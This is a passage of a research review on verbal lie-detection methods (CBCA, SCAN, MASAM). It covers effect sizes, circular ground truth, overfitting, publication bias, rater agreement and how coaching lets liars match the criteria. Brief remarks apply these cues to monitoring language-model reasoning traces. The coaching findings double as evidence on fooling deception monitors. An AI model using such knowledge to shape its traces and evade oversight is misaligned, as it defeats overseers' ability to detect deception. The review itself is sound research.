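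Two other criteria in the same group of extra criteria concern shape. Stock phrases that delay the story were slightly more common in invented accounts (d = −0.18), but the difference was not significant. Long-winded digressions about things the interviewer had not asked about were more common in true accounts (d = 0.41). Each result is based on three comparisons.

### Strong on average, hard to rely on

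The table gives two intervals for each criterion. The confidence interval shows how precisely the researchers know the average effect across all settings. For unstructured production it runs from 0.45 to 0.61, so the average is almost certainly above zero. The credibility interval shows how much the effect varies from one setting to another. This variation matters to an investigator who wants to use the criterion on insurance claims, because the average over all kinds of statement may be a poor guide to its effect there.

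Amado and colleagues calculate the credibility interval in two steps. They start by correcting for disagreement between assessors, whose ratings of single criteria had an average reliability of 0.61, where 1 would be perfect. Disagreement adds noise, and noise makes a difference look smaller than it is. The correction, which in essence divides d by the square root of the reliability, raises unstructured production from 0.53 to 0.69. Next they estimate how much the corrected effect varies between settings after removing the variation that chance would produce. For unstructured production the standard deviation is 1.155. In a bell curve, the middle 80% lies within 1.28 standard deviations of the average, so the interval is:

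0.69 ± 1.28 × 1.155 = −0.79 to 2.17

The effect would therefore be above 2.17 in a tenth of settings, where telling events out of order would be an excellent sign of truth. It would be below −0.79 in another tenth, where the same feature would be a fairly good sign of lying. The last column of the table uses the same method to estimate how often the effect would have the opposite sign from its average. For unstructured production, zero is 0.69/1.155 = 0.6 standard deviations below the average, and 28% of a bell curve lies below that point.

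The three criteria with the largest averages also have the three widest spreads. Descriptions of interactions, a content criterion, are a weaker but steadier sign of truth, with an average of only 0.27 and a credibility interval from −0.13 to 0.84. The strong structural criteria don't reverse more often than most others, because their averages are further from zero. But when one does reverse, the reversal can be large, and an assessor who relied on that criterion would do worse than chance.

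Chance and rater disagreement explain only 8% of the variation for unstructured production, 9% for quantity of details and 13% for logical structure. Something about the settings must explain the rest, but the data don't show what. The interviewer's influence is a likely candidate, since questions can impose an order on the answers. Amado and colleagues note that many of the studies used poorly trained interviewers and did not control for their influence.

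The effect of the criteria also depends on the type of event. It averaged 0.67 in five studies of real cases of sexual and partner violence, compared with 0.25 in experiments. But these figures cover all the criteria together, so they don't show that structure in particular distinguishes true from invented statements better in such cases.

### Measuring order with a language model

Some of the inconsistency might come from human assessors having different ideas of what counts as unstructured. A program would at least apply the same standard every time. Sap, Jafarpour and colleagues (2022), in *Imagined versus Remembered Stories*, proposed a measure called sequentiality, which uses a language model to estimate how smoothly a story flows. The model, GPT-3 in the original work, estimates how probable each sentence is if it knows only the topic, and again if it has also read the story so far.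 The score for a sentence is the improvement, adjusted for the sentence's length:

sequentiality = [log P(sentence, given topic and earlier sentences) − log P(sentence, given topic)] / length of sentence

In the story about the phone stolen on the tram, "I felt for my phone and it was gone" is much easier to predict after "somebody bumped into me", so it gets a high sequentiality score. A sentence about a boy with an ice cream is hardly easier to predict after one about checking the time, so it scores low. If invented stories follow scripts, they should have higher sequentiality than true ones, and Sap and colleagues found that they do.

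In *Fiction Flows*, Piper, Hamilton and colleagues repeated the test on a large scale with several language models and found the difference again when they used the original formula. But researchers who compared paragraphs from autobiographies with matched biographical ones found no significant difference in flow.

This result gives some support to the idea that invented stories are tidier, but the measure depends partly on content. A language model can predict the missing phone only because it has learned what tends to happen after someone bumps into a passenger. If we replaced the phone, the tram and the bump with nonsense words, most of that learning would be useless. The people who wrote imagined stories were also not necessarily trying to deceive anyone, so the result is better evidence about invention than about lying.

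### The 20/50/30 rule

SCAN's rule about proportions comes closer to pure shape than anything in CBCA, because once an analyst has decided where the main event starts and stops, only the proportions need to be calculated. Trainers still teach the rule. In a course by the training company Humintell (2025), students draw a box around the incident, count lines to find the percentage before, during and after it, and then examine the largest part. They also look for changes of pace, such as a statement that covers eight hours in one line and then two hours in six lines.

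Suppose someone writes 300 words about a stolen bicycle. The ideal statement would have 60 words on what came before the theft, 150 on the theft and 90 on what followed, or 20/50/30 percent. A writer who spends 150 words on the journey to the shop, 90 on the theft and 60 on the aftermath has proportions of 50/30/20. The gaps from the ideal are 30, 20 and 10 percentage points, which add up to 60. A program could calculate this total.

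Finding where the main event begins and ends is harder. The victim on the tram never saw the theft, so the main event could be the boy pushing past, the victim reaching for the phone, or everything in between. Each choice gives different proportions for the same text. Sapir also gave no theoretical reason why honest people should write in these proportions.

Bogaard and colleagues tested the rule along with the rest of SCAN. They asked 117 students in Maastricht to write one true and one fabricated statement about a recent negative event, in random order. The fabricated event had to be one that had not happened to the writer or to their friends or family. Students had up to five minutes to think of their stories, then wrote about one page for each with no time limit. A rater who had taken the official three-day SCAN course scored all 234 statements. She trained three other raters for two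 hours, and they divided the statements among themselves for a second scoring. None of the raters knew which statements were true, and their scores agreed well.

The raters found the expected structure in 67.5% of the true statements and 56.4% of the fabricated ones. An analyst who flagged every statement without it would have caught 44% of the fabrications and wrongly flagged about a third of the true accounts. The difference between the two rates came close to significance at the usual 5% level but did not reach it, so it also missed the stricter 1% level that Bogaard and colleagues set because they were testing many criteria. The average ratings imply an effect size (d) of about 0.23. The result is compatible with no effect or a small one in the direction SCAN predicts, but it hardly justifies the confidence that investigators place in the rule.

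The same study offers a test of the contradiction between SCAN and CBCA over corrections and out-of-order telling.

| Feature | True statements | Fabricated statements | SCAN's reading | CBCA's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous corrections | 56.4% | 58.1% | Lie | Truth |
| Out of sequence (SCAN adds irrelevant information) | 21.4% | 22.2% | Lie | Truth |
| Expected proportions | 67.5% | 56.4% | Truth | No such criterion |

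Corrections barely help distinguish fabricated statements from honest ones. An analyst who treated every correction as a sign of lying would catch 58% of the fabrications but falsely accuse 56% of the honest writers. Treating corrections as a sign of honesty would work no better.

This may be because these people wrote their statements. Oberlader and colleagues expect spontaneous corrections to be more common in speech, since a writer can think a sentence through before writing it down. A language model also writes, but it can't go back and delete a sentence, so its traces may resemble speech more than these statements do.

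Other methods worked on some of the same texts, so a poor set of lies doesn't explain SCAN's failure. About a quarter of the participants came from an earlier study by the same group, in which total scores for CBCA and reality monitoring distinguished the true statements from the fabricated ones. A formula combining the SCAN criteria correctly classified 59% of the truth tellers and 65% of the liars when the researchers tested it on the statements they had used to build it. These figures fell to 53% and just under 50% in cross-validation, which tests a formula on statements left out of the fitting.

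The only SCAN criterion that differed significantly between true and fabricated statements concerns wording. Writers changed their term for the same thing, such as "car" to "vehicle", in 24.8% of fabricated statements and 12% of true ones. In an earlier mock-crime experiment, Porter and Yuille tested three SCAN criteria, including the structure of the statement, and found no significant difference for any of them.

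### Why police statements might be different

Research on statements from police files supports the rule more. In *Are You Telling Me the Truth?*, Adams and Jarvis (2004) analyzed 60 narratives by suspects and victims and found that the length of the section about the crime itself helped to separate true narratives from deceptive ones. In *Indicators of veracity and deception* (Adams and Jarvis, 2006), the relative length of the opening section was the best predictor of deception. A statistical model that combined structural and content features classified 82.1% of the statements correctly.

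These results deserve some weight because the writers had much more at stake than students earning course credit. But the 82.1% is for the whole model, in which sensory details were the best predictor of truth, so it doesn't tell us how well proportions work alone. It is also harder to know who lied in a police file than in an experiment, and Bogaard and colleagues describe how this can make a method look more accurate in field studies than it is. If investigators wrongly believe a statement, they may stop investigating and never find the evidence that would have exposed the mistake. Researchers then can't count the case among the method's errors.

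The two kinds of study also involve different lies. Bogaard's students invented a whole episode, so every part of the story took the same sort of effort. A guilty burglary suspect can describe the afternoon leading up to the crime truthfully and at length, and has to lie only once the story reaches the house. The suspect would probably be comfortable with the opening and want to get through the middle quickly, which would make the opening long and the middle short. This difference might reconcile the findings, although nobody has tested the explanation by comparing both kinds of lie under the same conditions. If the explanation is right, proportions can help only when a false passage sits inside a mostly true account.

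### Structure in suspects' statements

SVA practitioners could object that none of this compares a statement with what that speaker would normally produce. In *A true denial or a false confession?*, Wojciechowski, Gräns and Lidén (2018) used a method meant to make this comparison, the Multivariable Adults' Statements Assessment Model (MASAM). It has 21 criteria, and assessors score each one three times, taking account of the event, the speaker and how the interview went. One criterion is the structure of the statement, which may be chronological, hierarchical or based on cause and effect. A chronological account therefore needn't count against a suspect whose interviewer asked for one.

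Law students in Sweden took a 20-hour course in the method and rated transcripts of suspects' interrogations on a scale from 1 to 6. They rated the structure of true statements slightly higher, with effect sizes of 0.24 in relation to the event, 0.24 in relation to the suspect and 0.18 in relation to the interview. All three differences were statistically significant. Psychology students in Poland did the same with files from Polish courts, but their effects of 0.19, 0.10 and 0.21 were not significant.

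Even the Swedish result may have little to do with lying. The material included 170 true confessions and 173 false denials, but only 17 true denials and 8 false confessions, counting each student's reading of a transcript separately. A rater who believed every confession and disbelieved every denial would have been right 93% of the time. A confession usually contains a story, whereas a denial may amount to "I wasn't there", so the ratings of structure could partly reflect this difference. The researchers found no separate effect of confessing on the total MASAM score, and true denials scored higher than false ones, but there were too few true denials to rule out this explanation.

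The Polish files contained many more true denials (240 readings, against 164 of false denials) but no false confessions. If the difference between confessing and denying had inflated the Swedish effects, the effects should be smaller in Poland, and the researchers found that they were. Other differences between the students or the courts could also explain the drop.

Some of the Polish students rated statements with SVA instead, which gives another set of results for the CBCA criteria:

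| Criterion | Average across studies of adults (Amado and colleagues) | Polish suspects (Wojciechowski and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Logical structure | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Unstructured production | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Quantity of details | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| Spontaneous corrections | 0.16 | −0.09 |

Only logical structure had a significant effect, and of the criteria in this table, it depends most on understanding what the suspect said. The drop in unstructured production from 0.53 to 0.11 is well within the range the credibility interval predicts. An investigator who chose unstructured production for its high average would have found it almost useless on these files.

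### Length

Length is the easiest feature to measure, and in some studies it separates true from invented accounts better than any of the structural criteria do on average. Niehaus (2001) interviewed 40 children aged four to twelve who had been in traffic accidents, and 40 others of similar age, sex and verbal ability who had to invent one. The true accounts averaged 1,003 words and the invented ones 435. In Wolf and Steller's study, women who had given birth spoke about it for about 40 minutes on average, while women inventing a birth spoke for about 22, though they had information brochures and a week to prepare.

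Other studies found smaller differences. Schubert (1999) had 25 young adults describe both a real driving test and an invented one to different interviewers. Only about a third said they had made up the false test freely. The others admitted borrowing from friends, family or the media, which may have helped them find things to say. Sporer (1998) asked trainee officers in Scotland about an overnight military exercise that only half of them had attended. The true accounts were slightly but not significantly longer.

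| Study | Event | Average words, true | Average words, invented | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf and Steller | Giving birth | 2,388 | 1,292 | 1.31 |
| Niehaus | Traffic accident | 1,003 | 435 | 1.24 |
| Schubert | Driving test | 584 | 451 | 0.54 |
| Sporer | Military exercise | 1,055 | 894 | 0.38 |
| Bogaard and colleagues | Recent negative event | 265 | 262 | 0.04 |

In the last study, Bogaard and colleagues found no difference in length, but they had told everyone to write about a page, and both liars and truth tellers did. The result shows how easily an instruction can remove a difference in length. It doesn't show that liars would write as much as truth tellers without one.

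The table also shows that length is informative only against a baseline, because no general cut-off would work. The average invented birth story is longer than the average true account in every other study. A cut-off of 1,840 words, halfway between the averages for true and invented birth stories, would misclassify the average true account from children, trainee officers and learner drivers as invented.

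Differences in length affect the other criteria as well. *The Role of Account Length in Detecting Deception* (2015) reports that reality monitoring criteria separated true from deceptive accounts only when the researchers did not control for the number of words. The criteria may therefore have mostly measured length rather than rich content, which would favor a content-blind monitor. But controlling for length may also hide a real difference. If people have more to say about events they remember, their accounts will be longer because they contain more details, and dividing the details by the word count removes that difference.

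True accounts can also be shorter than false ones, as they significantly were in the Polish court files that Wojciechowski and colleagues studied. Many of the true statements were confessions, and a suspect who admits taking the money may have little to add, while one who denies it has to explain where else the money came from. The students who rated these files with MASAM still tended to give the true statements higher marks for volume, which they judged in relation to the event, the suspect and the interview. A program that treated a higher word count as a sign of truth would have tended to rate the false statements as more credible.

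## Whether the forensic findings survive stricter tests

The averages for length, order and detail come from studies with several weaknesses. Researchers can be wrong about who lied in real cases, though they know this in experiments. In experiments, they often test a formula on the same statements they used to build it. Studies that find no difference may go unpublished, and the people who score the statements disagree with each other.

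### Ground truth that depends on the statement

CBCA looks far better in real cases than in experiments. In a 2015 meta-analysis of children's statements, Amado, Arce and Fariña found an effect size for the total CBCA score of 2.71 in field studies and 0.56 in experiments, after correcting both figures for disagreement between raters. If the cut-off were halfway between the average scores for true and false accounts, an assessor would catch 91% of false accounts with the field effect size and 61% with the experimental one.

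Some of this gap may be real, because a child probably has more to remember about abuse than about an event staged in a laboratory. But some of it could come from how researchers decide which accounts from actual cases are true.

Suppose a girl accuses her uncle of abuse and there is no physical evidence. If her account is detailed, the court's expert finds it credible and the prosecutor goes ahead. The uncle may then confess in return for a lighter sentence, and a researcher who treats the confession and the conviction as proof will file the account as true. If her account is thin, the case may collapse, and the researcher will file it as doubtful. Because the quality of the account helps decide which group it goes into, detailed accounts would pile up in the "true" group even if detail had nothing to do with truth. The expert's opinion, the confession and the verdict may also all go back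 to what the girl said, so they can't be assumed to be three independent pieces of evidence.

A German project by Steck and colleagues (2010) gives an idea of how large an effect circularity alone can produce. They studied 138 reports by court experts on statements about sexual abuse. The 79 statements the experts had judged credible contained 10.0 criteria on average, and the 59 they had judged not credible contained 2.5, an effect size of 3.45. But nobody had established which statements were true, and the experts had used the criteria to reach their conclusions, so the figure shows only that they applied their own method, which is what the project set out to examine. The field effect of 2.71 is closer to this figure than to the 0.56 from experiments.

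Amado and colleagues answered some of the criticism by recalculating the field effect from six studies that had matched the groups of children and reported how well raters agreed. The effect was 2.63, hardly changed. But matching the children doesn't solve the problem if confirming a case still depends on the statement.

Their data also contained an error from a thesis by Boychuk (1991), where a typing mistake had turned an effect of about 0.41 for details characteristic of the offense into 1.94. That criterion had the largest effect in the meta-analysis, and only five studies had measured it.

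### Field studies with independent evidence

To avoid this circularity, researchers need evidence that doesn't come from the statement itself. Akehurst, Manton and Quandte (2011) started with 176 cases from English police records. They accepted an account as true only if it met three of five conditions, including at least one strong one, such as medical evidence or a video of the event. They accepted an account as fabricated only with similarly strong evidence, such as security footage that showed the accused somewhere else at the time. This left only 31 statements.

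Of 36 field studies of CBCA, 22 fail a strict check of their ground truth and methods. Seven of the remaining 14 use records of criminal cases, nearly all of them about child sexual abuse. The other seven are quasi-experiments, in which researchers compare people who had an experience, such as giving birth, with people who had to invent one.

CBCA still works in the better studies, but its effect is much smaller than 2.71. The total score has an average effect of about 1.1 in the abuse cases and 1.0 in the quasi-experiments. Single criteria average a little over 0.5 in both, and most of them have medium to large effects. Sporer and colleagues, who also accepted only field studies with strict ground truth, found that single criteria had much larger effects than most signs of deception in earlier meta-analyses.

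The effects also varied with the share of true accounts in a study. In principle, the gap between two groups shouldn't depend on how many accounts are in each. One possible explanation is that studies with many confirmed cases set a different standard for confirming them.

Five of the abuse studies give an effect for the total score: the English study, Lamb and colleagues (1997) in Israel, Craig and colleagues (1999) in Utah, Roma and colleagues (2011) in Italy, and Welle and colleagues (2016) in Geneva.

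| Study | Confirmed accounts | Doubtful accounts | Effect for the total score | Average effect of single criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamb and colleagues | 76 | 13 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Craig and colleagues | 35 | 13 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| Akehurst and colleagues | 21 | 10 | 0.85 | 0.34 |
| Roma and colleagues | 60 | 49 | 2.66 | 0.91 |
| Welle and colleagues | 40 | 20 | 0.67 | 0.29 |

In the Italian study, Roma and colleagues reviewed 487 court cases and counted a case as confirmed only if it had good evidence, such as DNA or a tapped phone call. Their doubtful cases were acquittals without any corroborating evidence. When a court has little evidence besides a child's testimony, it is more likely to acquit if that testimony is weak. The doubtful group may therefore have been selected partly for weak testimony, which would make the comparison circular again. The children in the confirmed group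 were also 1.4 years older on average, and older children tend to score higher on CBCA. The other four studies average 0.73, which corresponds to 64% hits and 36% false alarms.

Mistakes about ground truth can also make an effect look too small. Abuse often leaves no physical evidence, so a doubtful group probably contains some true accounts. If a third of the doubtful accounts were true, a real difference of 1.0 would show up as about 0.67. So 0.73 could be either too low or too high.

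The results for structure are less consistent than those for total scores. In the Israeli cases, every statement had a logical structure, so the criterion couldn't separate true from false. In a small Austrian study of children's traffic accidents (Kirchler-Bölderl and colleagues, 2013), the invented accounts were much more logical than the true ones. Unstructured production was a better criterion, with significant effects in the expected direction in the Israeli cases and in the Scottish study of trainee officers.

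### Knowing the kind of event

Quasi-experiments mostly avoid circularity, because a hospital or a parent can confirm what happened. But their results can reflect ignorance rather than lying. In Wolf and Steller's study of childbirth, the mothers may have scored higher because they were telling the truth, or only because they knew what a birth is like. The study of Scottish trainees has the same problem, because the liars had missed the exercise they had to describe.

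This matters because some of the studies that Oberlader and colleagues reviewed found that familiarity with the kind of event affected scores more than truth did. Suppose that telling the truth raises a score by 0.5 standard deviations and familiarity raises it by 0.8. A liar who knows the kind of event will then outscore a truthful person who doesn't by 0.3 standard deviations on average. An assessor who judged the higher scorer more credible would choose the liar about 58% of the time.

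Schubert's study of driving tests avoids the problem because the same 25 people described a real test and an invented one, so all the liars knew what a driving test is like. The true accounts scored much higher on a total of seven criteria, with an effect size of 1.21. They were also longer, but length doesn't explain the whole difference, since they scored about 2.8 points per 100 words, compared with about 2.0 for the invented accounts.

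So familiarity can't account for everything that CBCA measures. But the study is small, and only one person scored the transcripts. Its one structural criterion, spontaneous corrections, was also the only one of the seven criteria that didn't differ significantly between real and invented tests.

### Formulas that fit one sample

Weighted formulas partly fit chance patterns in the data used to build them, so testing them on the same data makes them look more accurate than they are. Kleinberg, Arntz and Verschuere (2019), in *Being accurate about accuracy in verbal deception detection*, simulated data for 40 people and found that a formula using 19 criteria unrelated to lying could appear up to 84% accurate. Of the studies published between 2010 and 2017 that reported an accuracy, 81% had tested their formula on the data used to build it. In the simulations, testing this way inflated accuracy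 by an average of 12 percentage points, with a range of 6 to 29, at the sample sizes common in this field (40 to 240 people). For comparison, verbal methods beat guessing by only about 20 points on average.

Cross-validation removes most of the inflation. In Kleinberg and colleagues' simulations, cross-validated accuracy was always within five points of accuracy on new data.

In Sporer's study of the Scottish trainees, a formula using 17 criteria classified 81.9% of the 72 accounts correctly, and 72.2% under cross-validation. This drop of about ten points is close to what the simulations predict for a study of this size. The formula still did clearly better than guessing, so overfitting explains only part of the result.

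The person who scored the criteria did much worse than the formula. After reading about CBCA and practicing, she judged whether each account was true and was right 59.7% of the time, compared with an average of 58.3% for two untrained raters. She correctly accepted 91.7% of the true accounts but caught 27.8% of the lies, fewer than the 41.7% that the untrained raters caught.

Her scores must have contained useful information, because the formula used those same scores, but she may have had trouble turning them into a verdict. CBCA lists only signs of truth, and an assessor who looks for 19 of them will find a few in almost any account. The three raters in the Geneva study had a similar problem, even though they had plenty of experience with CBCA. They judged 80% to 90% of the confirmed accounts credible, but also about half of the doubtful ones (some of which may have been true).

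Better training might help. Niehaus trained two raters intensively for her study of children's traffic accidents, and they caught 77.5% of the invented accounts, while two untrained raters caught 50%. Each pair recognized 67.5% of the true accounts.

Knowing which verbal cues suggest lying seems to help untrained people judge true statements but not false ones. Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026), in *I Told You So!*, asked 246 people what they thought gave liars away and then had them judge statements. Those with more accurate beliefs about verbal cues rated true statements as slightly more credible, but they were no better at rating false ones. An earlier study had found the same result.

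Even a cross-validated formula may fail on a new group of people, because all the statements used to check it come from one sample. Leanne ten Brinke's research group predicted truthfulness with 90% accuracy from a combination of facial expressions, fewer words and tentative language such as "maybe". According to UBC Magazine's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think*, the combination did not generalize when ten Brinke tried it on new cases. Machine learning doesn't avoid this problem. In *Automated verbal credibility assessment of intentions*, classifiers sorted true and false descriptions of people's weekend plans with 74% and 81% accuracy, but the paper notes that researchers rarely test such systems on a new sample.

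A formula fitted to thousands of reasoning traces could still fail on another model if all the traces came from one model working on one kind of task.

### When disappointing results disappear

Pooling many studies doesn't help if the studies that found nothing are missing. Suppose each study compares 30 true accounts with 30 false ones. Chance alone then makes the observed effect vary around the real one, with a standard deviation of about:

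√(2/30) = 0.26

A result in the expected direction is statistically significant only if it is above 1.96 × 0.26, or about 0.51. If journals publish only significant results in a criterion's favor, the published effects will average about 0.60 for a worthless criterion and about 0.63 for one with a real effect of 0.2, so a reader of the journals could hardly tell the two apart.

Adding more biased studies makes the problem worse, because the confidence interval narrows around the wrong number and soon excludes zero. A meta-analysis of such studies can therefore reach a false-positive rate of 100%, finding an effect every time even if there is none.

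Oberlader, Quinten and colleagues (2021), in *Validity of content-based techniques for credibility assessment*, examined this problem using 71 studies. The answer depends heavily on which of several statistical methods is used to correct a meta-analysis for missing results. Oberlader (2019), in *Meta-Analyses on the Validity of Verbal Tools for Credibility Assessment*, reports that the corrected estimates ranged from no effect to a large one.

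The team therefore set conditions in advance that a method had to handle well, and only one method did. According to that method, CBCA and reality monitoring do distinguish true from invented statements. The effect is moderate to large, and the studies differ too much for a more exact figure. SCAN did not distinguish them. Setting the conditions in advance made it harder to pick whichever method gave the most favorable result, but the positive finding for CBCA still depends on a single method.

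In their earlier meta-analysis, Oberlader and colleagues found larger effects in unpublished studies than in peer-reviewed ones, the opposite of what we would expect if researchers mainly hid their failures. However, the unpublished studies that a reviewer finds may not be typical. Published studies can also omit results. Amado and colleagues note that some researchers left out criteria that had not separated true from false statements.

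Estimates from only a few small studies deserve the most suspicion. *Lessons From Pinocchio* uses simulations to argue that publication bias, low statistical power and small numbers of estimates may have greatly inflated many of the reported signs of deception. Among the structural features, this concern applies most to repetition, which had only four comparisons.

### A direct replication

In *The first direct replication on using verbal credibility assessment*, Kleinberg, Warmelink and colleagues (2018) repeated an experiment with ferry passengers. In the original, 84 people traveling from Portsmouth to Caen either told the truth or lied about their plans. Truth tellers mentioned more specific times, such as "half past seven", with an effect size of 0.54.

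The new study used 79 passengers on a ferry to the Dutch island of Terschelling. The researchers published their plan before collecting data, asked the same question about the day's timetable, and scored the answers by the original rules. Lara Warmelink, who led the original study, was on the team and approved the practice scoring. This time the effect was −0.14, so the liars mentioned times slightly more often than the truth tellers. The data were 3.6 times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. The liars also gave significantly more details about places, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

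The two results are less contradictory than they look. Both studies were small, and their confidence intervals (0.10 to 0.99 and −0.59 to 0.30) overlap, so a weak real effect would be compatible with both. The passengers also gave short answers about the future, whereas CBCA assessors work with long accounts of the past. The replication doesn't refute CBCA, but it does show that a single significant result for a single cue can be weak evidence. Kleinberg and colleagues called for larger preregistered replications run jointly by several laboratories.

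The deception researcher Timothy Levine expects little from such cues. He calls cue research "a poster child" for psychology's replication problems and criticizes overfitted models and analyses that researchers adjust until they get a significant result. But he accepts that liars give fewer details on average, and considers this probably the best documented cue.

### Whether raters agree on structure

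A criterion is of little use if two people reading the same statement can't agree on whether it is present. Hauch, Sporer and colleagues pooled 82 sets of results in *Can credibility criteria be assessed reliably?* (2017) and found acceptable agreement for most CBCA criteria on every measure except Cohen's kappa.

The structural criteria were among those that raters agreed on least. Hauch (2015), in *Meta-analyses on the detection of deception with linguistic and verbal content cues*, reports figures from an earlier version of the analysis. Unstructured production had the lowest correlation between raters of all 19 criteria, at 0.46, while most of the others reached at least 0.60. Four criteria had a kappa below 0.40, including logical structure, unstructured production and spontaneous corrections.

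Kappa measures how far raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so it can be low for features that nearly every account has, even when raters usually agree. Suppose two raters each find a logical structure in 95 of 100 accounts. By chance alone they would agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%. If they actually agree on 92%, kappa is only 0.16. The low score for logical structure may therefore mean that illogical accounts are rare rather than that raters are careless. But a feature that nearly every account has can't do much to separate true accounts from false ones.

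The definition of unstructured production itself seems to cause trouble. Raters have to decide whether a story is out of order but still coherent, which Hauch considers a very subjective judgment. More intensive training did not significantly improve agreement.

With this lower agreement figure, the correction described earlier would raise the average effect for unstructured production in adults from 0.53 to 0.78, instead of 0.69. Using a program to score the traces would avoid disagreement between raters, but that helps only if the program measures the property the raters were trying to judge.

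Total scores can completely hide disagreement between raters. If one rater finds criteria 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 in a statement and another finds 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, both give it five points even though they found no criterion in common. This is one reason Hauch and colleagues discourage using total scores.

### What raters know about the case

SVA assessors study the case file before they score a statement, so they may already have an opinion about the witness. Schemmel, Steinhagen and colleagues (2020), in *How Information on a Motive to Lie Influences CBCA-Based Ratings*, describe an earlier experiment in which some raters learned that the accused had child pornography on his computer, and others learned that the witness had a history of lying and had stolen from her mother. The two groups' CBCA scores for the statement differed by 0.83 standard deviations, which is more than the average difference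 between true and false accounts on any of the structural criteria.

Schemmel's team tested one kind of information, a motive to lie. They asked 300 people, nearly all of them students, to read a woman's account of sexual harassment by a coworker. Some readers learned that she might want revenge because he had been promoted ahead of her, some learned that she had no such motive, and the rest learned nothing about her motives. The researchers also used three versions of the account, with progressively fewer CBCA criteria.

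The motive clearly influenced whether readers believed the account. Over 80% of readers with no information about a motive believed each of the three versions, but only about half of those who knew of the possible revenge motive believed the medium- and low-quality versions. Schemmel and colleagues concluded that the motive did not affect how readers scored the account's quality. This conclusion is open to some doubt, because readers who knew of the motive gave the medium-quality version an average of 17.2 points out of 25, while those with no information gave it 19.3.

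Readers recognized which versions were richer, but they may not have needed to understand much of the story to do so. The three versions were 992, 528 and 297 words long, so ranking them by word count alone would have produced the same order.

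## Whether informed liars can produce the expected form

In most of these studies, the liars did not know what the assessors were looking for. A real suspect could find out from a lawyer or a search engine, and might then be able to produce it. When someone tells speakers beforehand which features an assessor wants, psychologists call it coaching. Aldert Vrij of the University of Portsmouth and his colleagues tested how coaching affects CBCA scores in three experiments.

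### Teaching liars the criteria

Vrij, Kneller and Mann (2000), in *The effect of informing liars about Criteria-Based Content Analysis*, randomly assigned 45 people to three groups. Truth tellers watched a video of an event and described it. Uninformed liars got only an outline of the video and had to describe the event as if they had seen it. Informed liars had the same task but learned about Criteria-Based Content Analysis (CBCA) first.

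The informed liars scored about as high as the truth tellers and significantly higher than the uninformed liars. A formula based on total scores could not separate informed liars from truth tellers, and a British CBCA expert judged most of the informed liars' statements to be true.

The expert might have accepted some of those lies without any coaching, just as the rater in Sporer's study of Scottish trainees accepted most of the lies she read. The truth tellers had also only watched a video, so their accounts set a fairly low standard. A German dissertation, Hänert (2007), *Die Validität inhaltlicher Glaubhaftigkeitsmerkmale unter suggestiven Bedingungen*, describes an experiment by Akehurst, Köhnken and Höfer (2001) in which accounts from people who had been photographed met more of the criteria than accounts from people who had watched a video of a photo session. The video watchers did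 no better than people who made up an account from a list of facts.

In Vrij's next two experiments, the truth tellers played Connect 4 with an experimenter. During the game a stranger came in, said he or she was hopeless at Connect 4, wiped some mathematical formulas off the blackboard and left. The liars never played. The experimenter told them that she had wiped the board herself, and asked them to tell an interviewer that a stranger had done it during a game. Some of the older participants instead had to answer an accusation that they had wiped the board.

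Vrij, Akehurst and colleagues (2002), in *Will the truth come out?*, tested undergraduates and children aged 5–6, 10–11 and 14–15. Truth tellers scored higher than liars only when the liars were uninformed. The youngest children were not coached, because some could not follow the instructions.

Vrij, Akehurst and colleagues (2004), in *Let Me Inform You How to Tell a Convincing Story*, repeated the experiment with 180 people and simpler coaching for the youngest. Everyone heard that the interviewer would be more likely to believe a detailed story, and that there was a reward for convincing her (£5 for undergraduates, £2 for older children and a present for the youngest). About half of the participants, including truth tellers as well as liars, also received this advice:

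- Give as many details as you can.
- Describe how people reacted to each other.
- Report what people said.
- Mention something unexpected, such as dropping some of the game's discs on the floor.
- Describe how you felt.
- Describe how the person who wiped the board seemed to feel.
- Admit it if you have forgotten something small.
- Feel free to correct yourself.

The participants then practiced with the experimenter, who asked questions to draw out anything they had missed from the first six items. All of this took less than ten minutes. The advice covered two of the structural criteria, quantity of details and spontaneous corrections, but not logical structure or telling events out of order.

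Raters scored 15 criteria, mostly giving one point if a criterion was present and none if absent. The paper reports average scores for people told only to give plenty of detail. The averages for people given the full advice can be estimated from its other figures.

| Average CBCA score (out of 15) | Told only to give detail | Given the full advice |
|---|---|---|
| Truth tellers | 6.5 | about 7.0 |
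| Liars | 5.8 | about 6.6 |

Coaching raised the liars' scores by only about 0.8 points, although it covered eight criteria and they had just rehearsed most of them. That was still enough to erase the truth tellers' lead, which had been only 0.7 points. An investigator comparing a coached liar with an honest witness who had only been told to give detail would find no useful difference in their scores.

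Some liars may score well on Criteria-Based Content Analysis (CBCA) without coaching. Among liars, social anxiety correlated at −0.39 with CBCA scores, so less socially anxious liars tended to score higher. Among truth tellers, the correlation was close to zero. Liars who were skilled at manipulating others in conversation also scored higher.

### Why the youngest children gained nothing

The effect of the full advice depended on age. These averages combine liars and truth tellers:

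| Age group | Told only to give detail | Given the full advice | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–8 | 5.29 | 5.31 | 0.02 |
| 11–12 | 5.63 | 6.94 | 1.31 |
| 14–15 | 6.36 | 7.13 | 0.77 |
| Undergraduates | 6.86 | 7.64 | 0.78 |

The youngest children learned only three of the criteria: details, interactions and conversations. The experimenter taught them through questions, such as what color the pretend visitor's hair was, and encouraged them to use their answers in the interview.

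The scoring may have hidden some of what these children learned. A child who already mentioned one of the visitor's remarks had earned the point for conversation, so adding three more did not raise the score. Even so, with 44 children in this age group, the results make it very unlikely that their gain was as large as that of the 11- and 12-year-olds.

Vrij and colleagues think a longer course might work, though they expect young children to be difficult to train. A parent would have much more than ten minutes to coach a child.

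### How much the coaching experiments can settle

When the groups are small, finding "no significant difference" between coached liars and truth tellers is weak evidence that they don't differ. Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. Amado and colleagues calculated the power of Vrij's first two experiments and of a 2013 study by Bogaard, Meijer and Vrij. A positive effect size means that truth tellers scored higher than coached liars.

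| Study | Effect size (d) | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Bogaard, Meijer and Vrij (2013) | −0.44 | 41% |
| Vrij and colleagues (2002) | 0.37 | 26% |
| Vrij and colleagues (2000) | 0.11 | 6% |

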